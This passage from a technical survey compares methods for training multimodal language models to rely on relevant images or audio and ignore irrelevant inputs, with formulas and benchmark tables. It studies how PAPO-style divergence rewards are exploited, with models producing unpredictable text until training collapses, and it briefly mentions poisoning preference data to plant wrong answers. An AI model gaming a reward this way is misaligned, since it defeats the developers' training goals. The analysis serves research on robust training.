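Later work uses the same benchmarks but does not try to replicate the result. Liu and colleagues cite MoD-DPO without rerunning it. *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs* (2026) tests both models that Chaubey and colleagues trained, and *CAD* (2026) tests Qwen2.5-Omni, but both papers compare their methods only with other training-free methods. A replication would be most informative if it used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, several training runs per method, and Liu and colleagues' answer scoring.

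A related experiment with plain DPO supports training in both directions. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) applied DPO to Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 1,834 preference pairs, and the model then followed misleading images less often. When the text came before the image, the model's preference for the image weakened slightly. But when the image came first, its preference for the text, which was already too strong, grew further. MoD-DPO alternates between batches of questions about the picture and about the sound, which should make such a one-sided shift less likely.

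## Can training for sensitivity go too far?

Training for sensitivity can go too far if it rewards the model for how much its output changes when an image is corrupted. The model can then increase its reward by giving worse answers to corrupted images, without reading clean ones any better.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and the wrong answer 0.1 on a clean image. If both answers are equally common, the best output without the evidence is (0.5, 0.5), as with the black frames earlier, and the KL divergence between the clean and corrupted outputs is 0.37 nats. If the model instead outputs (0.01, 0.99) on the corrupted image, the divergence is 3.8 nats, and if it gives the right answer a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 12.1 nats. Each further tenfold cut in that probability adds about 2.1 nats, without limit, but the answer on the clean image is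 no better. MoD-DPO's objective contains a similar reward for divergence, and its constant $\tau$ reaches zero if the weight on that reward is too large.

### How PAPO rewards use of the image

Perception-aware policy optimisation (PAPO), which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, adds this kind of reward to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The model writes a response to the original image. The program then computes how probable the same response would be if black squares covered about 60% of the image. The objective to maximise is

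$$\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{PAPO}}=\mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}+\gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{mask}}\big)-\eta_1 H[\pi_\theta]-\eta_2 H[\pi_{\mathrm{mask}}]$$

The first term is the GRPO objective, including its penalty for moving away from the reference model. The second rewards divergence between the outputs on the original and masked images. The last two penalise the entropy $H$ of each output to stop the model from exploiting the second term.

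The printed estimate of the divergence grows faster than a true KL divergence. For each response, it is $\rho-\ln\rho-1$, where $\rho$ is the response's probability with the original image divided by its probability with the masked one. This estimator should use the inverse of that ratio. For the example above with (0.01, 0.99), the printed formula would average 76 instead of 3.8. If the training code follows the printed formula, it rewards extreme divergence far more strongly than the stated objective would.

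### What PAPO gained

The table gives Qwen2.5-VL's average accuracy over nine scores from eight benchmarks, mostly on mathematics and diagrams. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the reference-model penalty and replaces questions for which the model's sampled answers are all right or all wrong. The last column averages the relative gains on the individual scores.

| Model and base algorithm | Without PAPO | With PAPO | Average relative gain |
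|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 47.92 | 49.92 | 4.4% |
| 7B, GRPO | 58.78 | 61.66 | 4.4% |
| 3B, DAPO | 52.40 | 55.24 | 5.5% |
| 7B, DAPO | 55.01 | 63.16 | 17.5% |

The 17.5% gain is weak evidence of better image use, because the DAPO baseline collapsed late in training. Wang and colleagues raised that baseline's average to 62.27, a relative gain of 15.9%, by adding only an entropy penalty. PAPO beats this stronger baseline by 0.9 points. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, also added an entropy penalty to their 7B DAPO baseline. It averaged 55.0% on a slightly different set of benchmarks, compared with 55.3% for PAPO.

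About 60% of the 7B model's total improvement with GRPO came from counting objects, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The other eight scores rose by 1.3 points on average.

There is also some direct evidence of better perception. Wang and colleagues read 200 wrong answers from a model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% to misreading the image, such as linking a length to the wrong side of a triangle. PAPO reduced these errors by 30.5%. In a separate sample of 60 questions with such errors, the PAPO model answered 41% correctly and got another 25% wrong for a different reason.

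### How the training collapses

The divergence reward works best at a weight close to one that makes the model's accuracy collapse. Wang and colleagues found that the 3B model's average accuracy rose from 47.92 without the reward to 48.55, 49.26 and 49.92 as they raised the weight, $\gamma$, to 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. At 0.04, accuracy fell to 34.38, and the entropy penalties did not prevent the drop.

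Larger models collapse more easily. Without entropy penalties, a weight of 0.02 worked for the 3B model but made the 7B model collapse. Blacking out the whole image also made models collapse sooner. Even when the 3B model was trained this way without collapsing, it averaged only 48.51. Wang and colleagues suggest that a fully black image teaches the model to attend to the picture regardless of its content.

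The collapsed models began with the problem and then drifted into unrelated words and numbers, which differs somewhat from the two-answer example. GPT-4.1-mini rated their responses about 18% less relevant to the question than those of a GRPO model, and the divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to earn the reward by writing unpredictable text.

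They describe several warning signs:

- The perception loss falls sharply while the training reward collapses. Since the method rewards divergence, the loss is presumably plotted with a minus sign, so that a fall means the divergence has shot up.
- More and more tokens reach the limit that GRPO places on increases in probability.
- Entropy rises on both the original and the masked images.

The third sign suggested using the entropy penalties. Wang and colleagues compared four remedies on a 7B run that would otherwise have collapsed. GRPO alone averaged 58.78.

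| Remedy | Effect on collapse | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty for leaving the reference model | Prevented | 60.42 |
| Entropy penalty on the original image | Prevented | 61.12 |
| Entropy penalty on the masked image | Delayed | Not reported |
| Both entropy penalties | Prevented | 61.66 |

The penalty on the masked output works directly against extreme divergence because the formula in the paper uses the log-probability of the response that the model wrote for the original image. To keep the penalty small, the model has to keep that response fairly likely with the masked image too. A true entropy penalty would not discourage extreme divergence, since an output can give that response a chance of one in a million and still have almost no entropy.

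The penalties also have to be strong enough. The model still collapsed late in training with both weights at 0.01, but not at 0.03 or 0.05. The collapsed run averaged 59.35, slightly more than GRPO, because its counting accuracy had risen to 92.5%, which offset losses on seven of the nine scores. Without the reference-model penalty, even entropy weights of 0.03 did not prevent a run with $\gamma=0.02$ from collapsing.

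### Irrelevant images of random noise

PAPO applies its reward to every question and every token, so it might also teach a model to depend on images that don't matter. To test this, Wang and colleagues attached images of random noise to text-only questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.23 | 31.57 |
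| GRPO | 39.34 | 50.76 |
| PAPO | 40.74 | 50.55 |

PAPO did about as well as GRPO, so there is no sign that the extra reward made irrelevant images more harmful. But the test cannot show how harmful they were, because the table has no scores for the same questions without an image. It also doesn't include how many answers changed. Random noise is also a milder distraction than the photographs and screenshots in Cai and colleagues' tests.

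### Why one method uses masks and another uses noise

Wang and colleagues advise against Gaussian noise because even high levels of it leave too much of the image readable. MoD-DPO, however, did best with heavy noise. The two results are compatible, since MoD-DPO gained almost nothing from noise that left its inputs recognisable.

Noise strength probably explains part of the difference. Diffusion shrinks the original signal as well as adding noise to it. In one common schedule, the variance of the noise added at each step rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. After ten steps, 99.9% of the signal's amplitude remains. After 500 steps, 28% remains, and the noise is more than three times as strong as the remaining signal. Chaubey and colleagues may have used a different schedule, but 500 steps would still remove far more of the signal than ten. Wang and colleagues support their advice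 with example images, and the alternatives they compare in training are all masks.

The training material also matters. PAPO trains largely on mathematical diagrams and charts, where dark lines and labels on a white background stay legible under considerable noise, whereas MoD-DPO uses questions about objects and sounds in ordinary videos.

Visual evidence that survives the corruption also does more harm in PAPO than in MoD-DPO. If a noisy diagram is still readable, the answer should stay the same, but PAPO rewards the model for changing it. In MoD-DPO, the noisy inputs only adjust the weight of each preference pair, so noise that is too weak wastes computation but does not train the model to misread a legible picture.

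Masks can also leave evidence visible. PAPO hides each 14-by-14-pixel patch independently with a probability of 0.6, so a label that fits inside one patch stays fully visible 40% of the time. Evidence spread over ten patches disappears completely in 0.6% of cases. PAPO did worse when it hid the most prominent objects instead of random patches. A separate vision model picked out those objects without seeing the question, and the most prominent object is not always the one the question is about.

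### Limiting the reward

A simple way to stop the reward from growing without limit is to cap it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *See Less, See Right*, do this in a method called bi-directional perceptual shaping (BiPS). They train on charts drawn by computer code, so a language model can edit the code to remove exactly the curve or bar that a question depends on while leaving the axes and legend in place. The separation reward is

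$$\min\Big(0.2,\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid I,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{abl}}\big)\Big)$$

where $I$ is the original chart and $\pi_{\mathrm{abl}}$ is the output on the edited one. For a clean output of (0.9, 0.1), the reward stops growing once the first answer's probability on the edited chart has fallen to about 0.62.

BiPS also treats $\pi_{\mathrm{abl}}$ as fixed during each training step, so the model cannot increase the reward by making its answer to the edited chart worse. However, this reward does not depend on which answer is correct. If the answer probabilities are (0.5, 0.5) for the edited chart, then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for the clean chart receive the same reward, so the reward for correct answers is needed to favor the correct one.

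In an earlier stage of training, BiPS uses a second version of each chart that keeps only the parts the question needs, and penalises the model if its output on this version differs from its output on the original. The method therefore trains invariance to irrelevant parts of an image as well as sensitivity to relevant ones. The table shows accuracy on CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers.

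| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CharXiv accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 42.5% |
| GRPO | 44.3% |
| GRPO + invariance term | 47.2% |
| GRPO + separation term | 47.7% |
| Both, trained at the same time | 46.4% |
| Both, separation first | 46.8% |
| Both, invariance first (BiPS) | 49.4% |
| BiPS with random masks | 44.8% |

Training on both terms at once was worse than using either alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two terms pull the model in conflicting directions. With random masks covering 60% of patches, almost all of the advantage over GRPO disappeared. They argue that a random mask sometimes removes only distractions, which should make the model more confident in its answer, and that pushing the two outputs apart is then counterproductive. Even with the cap, accuracy fell when they raised the weight of either term to 0.08.

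Another option is to replace KL divergence with a measure that has a maximum. Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, wanted to train a text-only model away from a version of itself that had seen the answer in advance. They rejected maximising KL because it has no upper limit and because its estimates become noisier as responses grow longer. Their starting point is Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL to total variation (TV):

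$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)\ \ge\ 2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)^2,\qquad \mathrm{TV}\le 1$$

Their program estimates a related quantity by having a judge model compare pairs of responses. The table shows the measures themselves for the example with a clean output of (0.9, 0.1).

| Output on corrupted image | KL (nats) | KL capped at 0.2 | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
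| (0.01, 0.99) | 3.8 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| (0.000001, 0.999999) | 12.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

Total variation removes nearly all the incentive to go from the second row to the third. But it still rewards a confident wrong answer more than twice as much as appropriate uncertainty, so a bounded measure is not necessarily safe. Only the capped KL gives all three rows the same reward.

### Using divergence to weight tokens

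Several newer methods use divergence to decide how much each token of a response should count in training, rather than as a reward. Most tokens in a written solution hardly depend on the image, while a few, such as an angle read from a diagram, depend on it heavily.

Huang and colleagues train only on the 40% of tokens in each response that change most when the image is masked, and give somewhat more weight to responses that, as a whole, depend more on the image. Their 7B model averaged 57.5%, compared with 55.3% for PAPO. Most of the gain comes from selecting those tokens. Without the weighting of responses, training on the selected 40% gave 57.1%, while training on a random 40% gave 54.8%. At 32 billion parameters, the full method reached 64.6%, compared with 63.5% for DAPO. The training still included an entropy penalty.

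*Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces perception-grounded policy optimisation (PGPO), which gives every token a bounded weight instead of selecting some and dropping the rest. PGPO replaces each token's divergence $S$ with $\ln(1+S)$ and rescales the results within the response to lie between 0 and 1. It then lowers the weight of tokens that score below 0.4 and raises the weight of those above it. Finally, it adjusts the weights so that they average 1.

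If three tokens have divergences of 0, 0.1 and 4 nats, their weights are 0, 0.14 and 2.86. Tripling the last divergence to 12 nats raises its weight only to 2.91. The weights multiply the score that GRPO gives the whole response, so divergence alone brings no reward, and image-dependent tokens receive a larger penalty when the final answer is wrong.

In Ye and colleagues' comparison of 7B models, DAPO averaged 52.7%, PAPO 53.6%, Huang and colleagues' method 54.1% and PGPO 54.7%. The differences are small, but PGPO trained stably without an entropy penalty, while DAPO collapsed. DAPO's score comes from its best point before the collapse. The extra pass without the image lengthened training by about 10% for the 3B model. Giving DAPO the same additional time raised its average by only 0.1 points.

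Large divergence under a mask can also come from a token that is unstable under any change. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, therefore measure each token twice. A heavy mask gives its dependence on the image, $S$, and faint Gaussian noise that leaves the content intact gives its instability, $S'$. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, the score is

$$\max(0,\ S-S')$$

A token with $S=2$ and $S'=0.2$ scores 1.8, while one with $S=S'=2$ scores zero. An S-shaped function then converts the score to a weight between 0.1 and 4. A good token should change when the masks remove the evidence but stay the same when noise makes the image grainy. Without the noise measurement, the 7B model's average fell from 62.5% to 61.2%. It fell further, to 60.2%, without the S-shaped function, which suggests that limiting the weights matters at least as much as filtering out unstable tokens.

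*Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) applies bounded weights separately to the part of a response that describes the picture and the part that reasons about it. For the description, it compares each token's probability given the original image with its probability given a masked version. For the reasoning, it keeps the image and compares the probabilities with and without the model's own description, so a token in a correct response gains credit if it depends on that description.

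## What else makes a model ignore irrelevant input?

Fine-tuning on corrupted copies of ordinary training questions can make a model ignore most irrelevant text and images, without any preference pairs. Other methods change how the model answers without changing its weights. They weaken one input inside the network, add an instruction, take a vote among several answers, or subtract the prediction the model makes when given a corrupted input. These methods tend to help less or use more computation, and some require knowing which input the question is about.

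### Fine-tuning on corrupted copies

Cai and colleagues train on three kinds of questions. Image-classification questions need only the picture, written exam questions need only the text, and ordinary questions about images may need both. For the first two kinds, the training program adds a copy of each question with the irrelevant input corrupted and the correct answer unchanged. The corruptions are the unrelated facts, false descriptions and unrelated images from the team's diagnostic tests. The loss has three parts:

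$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sup}}+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}}$$

The first is the usual supervised loss, which falls as the correct answer becomes more likely. The second is the same loss under the optimised perturbations introduced earlier, which a mask confines to the irrelevant input. The program finds each perturbation $\delta$ of the token vectors $Z$ by repeating the step

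$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sup}}(f(Z+\delta))\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ applies the cap $\epsilon$. Standard attacks of this type use only the sign of the gradient, which moves every number by the same amount. Cai and colleagues use the gradient itself, so the numbers that affect the loss most move furthest. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, they take two steps with $\eta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.001$.

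The third part penalises any difference between the outputs for the original and the corrupted copy. For an answer of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cons}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid r,u,q,y_{<i})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid r,u',q,y_{<i})\big)$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the answer's earlier tokens. This is the invariance requirement used directly as a loss. In MoD-DPO, the noisy inputs change only the weight of each preference pair, but here training can lower the loss by changing the model's output on the corrupted copy. There is no matching term for sensitivity. Only the supervised loss gives the model a reason to use the relevant input, and training never shows what to do when that input is missing.

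The table shows what each part contributed. The first three columns give accuracy on Caltech-101 photographs with misleading text, and the last column gives LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on OpenBookQA science questions paired with an unrelated photograph.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP-7B | InstructBLIP-13B | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 17.5 | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| Ordinary image questions only | 46.3 | 23.1 | 11.6 | 55.5 |
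| All three kinds, with corrupted copies | 99.0 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 77.2 |
| Copies + consistency penalty | 98.8 | 99.6 | 99.5 | 81.3 |
| Copies + optimised perturbations | 98.8 | 49.2 or 85.2 | 99.1 | 81.0 |
| Full method | 99.3 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 81.0 |

Training on corrupted copies was enough for LLaVA but not for either InstructBLIP model. InstructBLIP-13B answered only 13.8% of questions correctly when given misleading text, even though its training included such text with the correct answers. The reason is unclear, but adding the consistency penalty solved the problem in both sizes. The evidence for optimised perturbations is less certain because Cai and colleagues report two different accuracies for InstructBLIP-7B.

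Random noise did about as well as the optimised perturbations on LLaVA-1.5-7B (99.1% with misleading text and 79.8% with an unrelated photograph). The comparison is uneven, though, because the random noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, while the optimised perturbations for this model were capped at 0.001.

Part of the gain on science questions comes from training on OpenBookQA, since LLaVA's accuracy with an image of random pixels rose from 62.4% to 81.8%. A better measure of robustness is how much more accuracy LLaVA loses with a photograph than with random pixels, which fell from 6.0 points to 0.8. By the limits derived earlier, the flip rate after training could still be anywhere from 0.8% to 37.2%. For the photographs with misleading text, accuracy was 99.3% with and without the text, so the flip rate can be at most 1.4%.

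### Corruptions and tasks absent from training

Cai and colleagues tested the trained models on new material, using scanned text, app screenshots, and two datasets absent from training, Food-101 and ARC-Challenge. Each cell gives accuracy without the corruption, then with it.

| Test | Model | No training | Corrupted copies only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, screenshot | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.4 → 50.2 | 78.6 → 78.0 | 81.8 → 81.2 |
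| OpenBookQA, screenshot | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 85.9 → 69.3 | 90.2 → 85.8 | 90.9 → 90.7 |
| MMLU, screenshot | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.3 → 57.0 | 70.4 → 63.7 | 69.8 → 69.7 |
| Food-101, scanned text | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.2 → 83.6 | 91.3 → 83.5 | 92.1 → 89.5 |
| Food-101, misleading text | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 90.2 → 31.0 | 91.3 → 40.2 | 92.1 → 69.0 |

The full method almost eliminated the losses from screenshots, including for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was only partly protected by corrupted copies alone. On ARC-Challenge, it reduced that model's loss from 6.0 points to 1.5, although accuracy without screenshots fell from 85.6% to 84.1%.

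Robustness learned on one set of pictures doesn't always transfer to another, as the last row shows. LLaVA had trained on misleading descriptions of objects, but its score still fell 23 points when it was given misleading descriptions of food. On the same test, InstructBLIP-7B lost only 1.9 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost none.

Accuracy on ordinary questions about images rose after the training. The average across three benchmarks (ScienceQA, MM-Bench and SEED-Bench) went from 63.8% to 66.8% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 72.5% to 76.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 80.3% to 80.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Fine-tuning on ordinary image questions alone accounts for 3.0 points of the 3.9-point gain for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only 0.2 points of the 3.0-point gain for LLaVA. On TextVQA, where the model writes its own answers about text in photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 81.4% to 84.8%.

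These results depend on the mask. When Cai and colleagues removed it and perturbed every input, including those for ordinary image questions, LLaVA's average on the three benchmarks fell to 61.5%, below its score before training. Its accuracy on OpenBookQA with screenshots was 62.7%, compared with about 81% with the mask.

All the extra computation happens during training. On eight A100 GPUs, training LLaVA-1.5-7B took 6 to 6.5 hours, compared with 4 for ordinary fine-tuning, and training Qwen2.5-VL-3B took 3.5 to 4 hours, compared with 1.5.

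### Turning down the sound inside the model

Sun and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and build on their finding that damping a late audio layer reduces flips on text questions. Their method, ICAP-Gate, multiplies the output $z$ of that layer by a factor that depends on the instruction $I$:

$$\tilde z=g(I)\,z,\qquad g(I)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }I\text{ explicitly asks about the audio}\\ \lambda&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

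Each model keeps the damping factor $\lambda$ already chosen for it. A short program looks for cue words in the instruction and sets $g$ before the model starts to answer.

The gate fully protects speech transcription. On 400 recordings, permanent damping raised Phi-4-multimodal's word error rate from 2.5% to 18.7% and Voxtral's from 16.7% to 61.1%. With the gate, every model's error rate was identical to its rate without damping. This was necessarily so, because the program recognised all 400 transcription requests and left the audio layer untouched. The test shows that the gate works when a user explicitly asks about the audio.

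Sun and colleagues tested the recognition step separately on 240 hand-picked instructions, half of which needed the audio. The program caught all 40 explicit audio requests, but missed all 40 that depended on the audio only implicitly and all 40 that paraphrased a request without a cue word. It also left the audio on for 40 text tasks whose instructions mentioned audio only to rule it out. Its accuracy was 50%, which is chance level, although the set deliberately contains many hard cases.

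If the program leaves the audio on unnecessarily, the model behaves as it would without the gate. But if the program misses a request about the sound, the model has to answer with most of the signal at that layer removed. Transcription was the only audio task in the experiment, so we don't know how much this would harm answers to a question such as "Is a dog audible?"

### Prompting and majority voting

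The simplest remedy is an instruction. Li and colleagues put the sentence "Focus on the text or audio that contains useful information." before each question. They tested it on two models, two benchmarks and three kinds of irrelevant sound. The share of answers that switched between right and wrong fell in seven of the twelve combinations and rose in the other five.

Self-consistency worked more reliably. The model writes eight responses with some randomness, and the most common answer is used. This lowered the share of switched answers in all twelve combinations, by 21% to 57%. With silence attached to arithmetic problems, for example, the share for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B fell from 10.2% to 4.3%.

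More stable answers did not always mean less harm from the sound. On ARC-Challenge, everyday sounds lowered Phi-4-multimodal's accuracy by 3.4 points without voting (from 78.8% to 75.4%) and by 7.5 points with voting (from 83.7% to 76.2%). Accuracy was still higher with voting, both with and without the sounds.

For example, suppose a model picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time without sound and 40% of the time with it. A majority vote among eight independent responses, with ties broken at random, would be right 71% of the time without sound and 29% of the time with it. Voting averages out random variation between responses, but it amplifies the effect of the sound if the sound consistently pushes the model towards one answer.

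Sun and colleagues compared all three remedies on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The table gives flip rates in percent, each relative to the same method's answers without sound. The last column gives the average time per ARC question with everyday sounds.

| Method | ARC, everyday sound | ARC, speech | MMLU, everyday sound | MMLU, speech | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 11.1 | 16.1 | 18.9 | 6.9 |
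| Prompt | 8.6 | 12.1 | 17.3 | 27.4 | 6.6 |
| Gate | 7.0 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 15.6 | 7.3 |
| Vote among eight | 5.2 | 5.4 | 11.7 | 14.7 | 63.5 |

The voting figures for MMLU come from a sample of 1,000 questions, on which the gate's flip rates were 12.8% and 15.9%. Voting had the lowest flip rate in every column, but its advantage over the gate was clearly larger than chance would explain only for ARC with speech. Voting also took about nine times as long as answering once, while the gate took about as long as an ordinary answer.

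The prompt made performance much worse on MMLU with speech, where accuracy fell from 67.3% without sound to 60.6% with speech. This may be because telling a model to look for useful information in "text or audio" draws attention to the speech, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

A longer prompt also failed to help with images. Cai and colleagues asked models to work through what the image shows, what the question is and whether anything is misleading before answering. This prompt lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on Caltech-101 from 57.4% to 36.0% with misleading text and from 97.0% to 80.9% without it, so it made the model's answers worse in general.

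### Subtracting a corrupted prediction

Contrastive decoding compares the model's prediction from the real input with its prediction from a corrupted one, and moves the answer away from the second. In visual contrastive decoding (VCD), an earlier method for image models, the corruption is noise in the picture. Jung, Jang and Chung (2025), in *AVCD*, give the formula, which works on the raw scores (logits) that the model assigns to each possible next token:

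$$\text{logit}=(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y\mid v,q)-\alpha\,\text{logit}(y\mid v',q)$$

Here $v$ is the picture, $v'$ is the corrupted version and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the subtraction. If a token is about as likely without the picture as with it, the model may be relying on the language prior, and the subtraction lowers that token's score relative to tokens that the picture supports. Another rule excludes tokens that had very low probability before the subtraction.

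The table applies the formula with $\alpha=1$ to the barking video and the question "Is a dog visible?" The model wrongly gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6. In the first row, its log-odds of "Yes" are 0.41 with the clean picture and 1.39 with a noisy one, so the formula gives log-odds of $2\times0.41-1.39=-0.57$, or a probability of 0.36.

| Corrupted input | P(yes), clean | P(yes), corrupted | P(yes), after subtraction |
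|---|---|---|---|
| Picture; the model falls back on the barking | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Picture; the model reports no dog in the noise | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.90 |
| Soundtrack; the barking is gone | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.84 |

Only the first row corrects the error. The second makes it worse because the model happened to answer correctly when given noise, and MoD-DPO's sensitivity bonus has the same weakness. In the third row, corrupting the irrelevant input makes the error worse because the subtraction amplifies the influence of whichever input is corrupted.

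AVCD, the audiovisual version, avoids choosing between sound and picture by hand. It measures how much attention the model pays to the text, the sound and the picture, and treats the input with the most attention as dominant. It then masks the most-attended tokens of the other two inputs, separately and together. If the text is dominant and sound and picture have equal weights $\alpha$, the combined score is

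$$(2+2\alpha)\,\ell(v,a)+\ell(v',a)+\ell(v,a')-2\alpha\,\ell(v',a')$$

where $\ell$ stands for the logits with the picture $v$ and soundtrack $a$, and a prime marks a masked input. Jung and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2.5 for AVHBench, which gives the four terms weights of 7, 1, 1 and −5. The method therefore subtracts only the prediction that the model makes with both sound and picture masked, which mostly reflects the language prior.

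This helps if the language prior causes the error, but may not if the soundtrack does. Suppose masking the picture and masking the sound have the effects in the first and third rows of the table. If the probability of "Yes" with both masked is 0.8, the total is −3.6 and the answer changes to "No". If that probability is 0.5, the total is +3.4 and the wrong answer stays. In that case the barking caused the error, and the formula has no term that removes its effect.

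On AVHBench, AVCD raised the accuracy of VideoLLaMA2 from 78.05% to 81.95%, and that of video-SALMONN from 60.00% to 66.83%. Applying VCD's formula to sound and picture without the new weights lowered VideoLLaMA2's accuracy to 62.44%. Every AVHBench accuracy in the paper matches a whole number of correct answers out of 205, so the test probably used 205 of the benchmark's 5,302 questions. If so, VideoLLaMA2 answered eight more questions correctly with AVCD. On MUSIC-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances, VideoLLaMA2's accuracy rose only from 81.30% to 81.58%.

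AVCD can require three extra passes through the model for each token, but it skips them when the model is confident about the next token. With a fairly strict rule for when to run the extra passes, AVCD took about 10% less time per token than VCD and still reached 80.98% on AVHBench.

Chaubey and colleagues compared both methods with MoD-DPO++ on Qwen2.5-Omni. Their VCD is the version that Jung and colleagues adapted for sound and video.

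| Method | AVHBench average | "Yes" questions | "No" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.07 | 60.50 | 83.65 |
| VCD | 74.74 | 61.64 | 87.84 |
| AVCD | 75.57 | 62.85 | 88.28 |
| MoD-DPO++ | 80.42 | 74.50 | 86.34 |

MoD-DPO++ had the highest average, but its lead over AVCD came entirely from questions whose correct answer is "Yes". AVCD was better at rejecting things that were not there. Much of the lead may depend on the disputed matching task, which supplied 5.0 of MoD-DPO++'s 8.4-point gain over the unmodified model. The other two tasks contributed 3.4 points, about the same as AVCD's total gain of 3.5. The published comparison doesn't break AVCD's gain down by task, so the two methods could be close on questions about what is visible or audible. But on CMM, MoD-DPO++ led AVCD on both kinds of question, by 2.0 and 1.6 points.

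### Which methods need to know the relevant input?

Many of these methods use a label that marks one input as relevant. Some need the label only during development, while others need it each time the model answers.

| Method | Source of the label in development | Source of the label in use | Extra computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted copies | The dataset each question comes from | None needed | None |
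| MoD-DPO | The wording of each training question | None needed | None |
| Audio gate | Text-only test questions | Cue words in the instruction | Almost none |
| Prompt | None | None needed | Almost none |
| Vote among eight | None | None needed | Seven to nine times the total time |
| VCD | None | The developer's fixed choice of input to corrupt | One extra pass per token |
| AVCD | None | The model's own attention | Up to three extra passes per token |

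VCD's fixed choice suits a model that takes only images and text, because the developer can assume that the picture matters. It suits an omni model less well, because a user can ask about the picture and then about the sound in the same clip. The developer would have to add a step that classifies each question, and the audio gate's trouble with paraphrases shows that a list of cue words is not enough. A language model could classify the questions instead, but this would require another call.

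AVCD uses attention to choose the dominant input, so it needs no outside label. But attention measures how strongly an input influences the model, not whether it should. A misleading soundtrack may attract a lot of attention for the same reason that it causes errors. On AVHBench, always treating the text as dominant gave the same accuracy as choosing by attention, 81.95%. For videos without sound, choosing by attention gave 75.2% on one benchmark, compared with 74.2% for always choosing the text.

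The two training methods are the most convenient to use because the model has learned to infer from the question which input matters. Their labels were easy to obtain because the training questions were clear-cut. Cai and colleagues label whole datasets, so an image attached to an exam question is always labelled irrelevant. In a real conversation, a user may attach a photograph to a written question because it contains part of the answer.

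## Do preference-tuned models withstand deliberate attacks?

Preference-tuned models can resist many deliberate attacks if developers include such attacks in training. The protection weakens when the attacker makes larger changes or searches more thoroughly. Attackers can also tamper with the preference data, where a few altered training images can make the tuned model give a particular wrong answer. Most of the evidence concerns attacks on images the model needs to answer the question, and there is far less on attacks through irrelevant inputs.

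### Average noise and the worst case

A random-noise test, such as the one Chaubey and colleagues ran on MoD-DPO, measures the average damage from changes drawn by chance. An attacker looks for the most damaging change of a given size:

$$\text{Noise test:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)\big]\qquad\qquad \text{Attack:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)$$

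Here $x$ is the input, $\delta$ the change, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget. For images, researchers usually write $\epsilon$ as a fraction with denominator 255, because colour values run from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

A linear model shows how much more an attack can shift a model's output than random noise of the same size. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer are a weighted sum of $n$ colour values, and all the weights have the same size $w$. If each value goes up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is $\epsilon w\sqrt n$. An attacker who chooses every direction can make the effects add up to $\epsilon wn$, which is $\sqrt n$ times as much. A 336 by 336 pixel image has 338,688 colour values, so the ratio is about 582.

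If random noise typically shifts the log-odds of the right answer by 0.01, a noise test would show almost no effect. The worst input change of the same size as the noise would shift them by 5.8, enough to cut the answer's probability from 95% to 5%.

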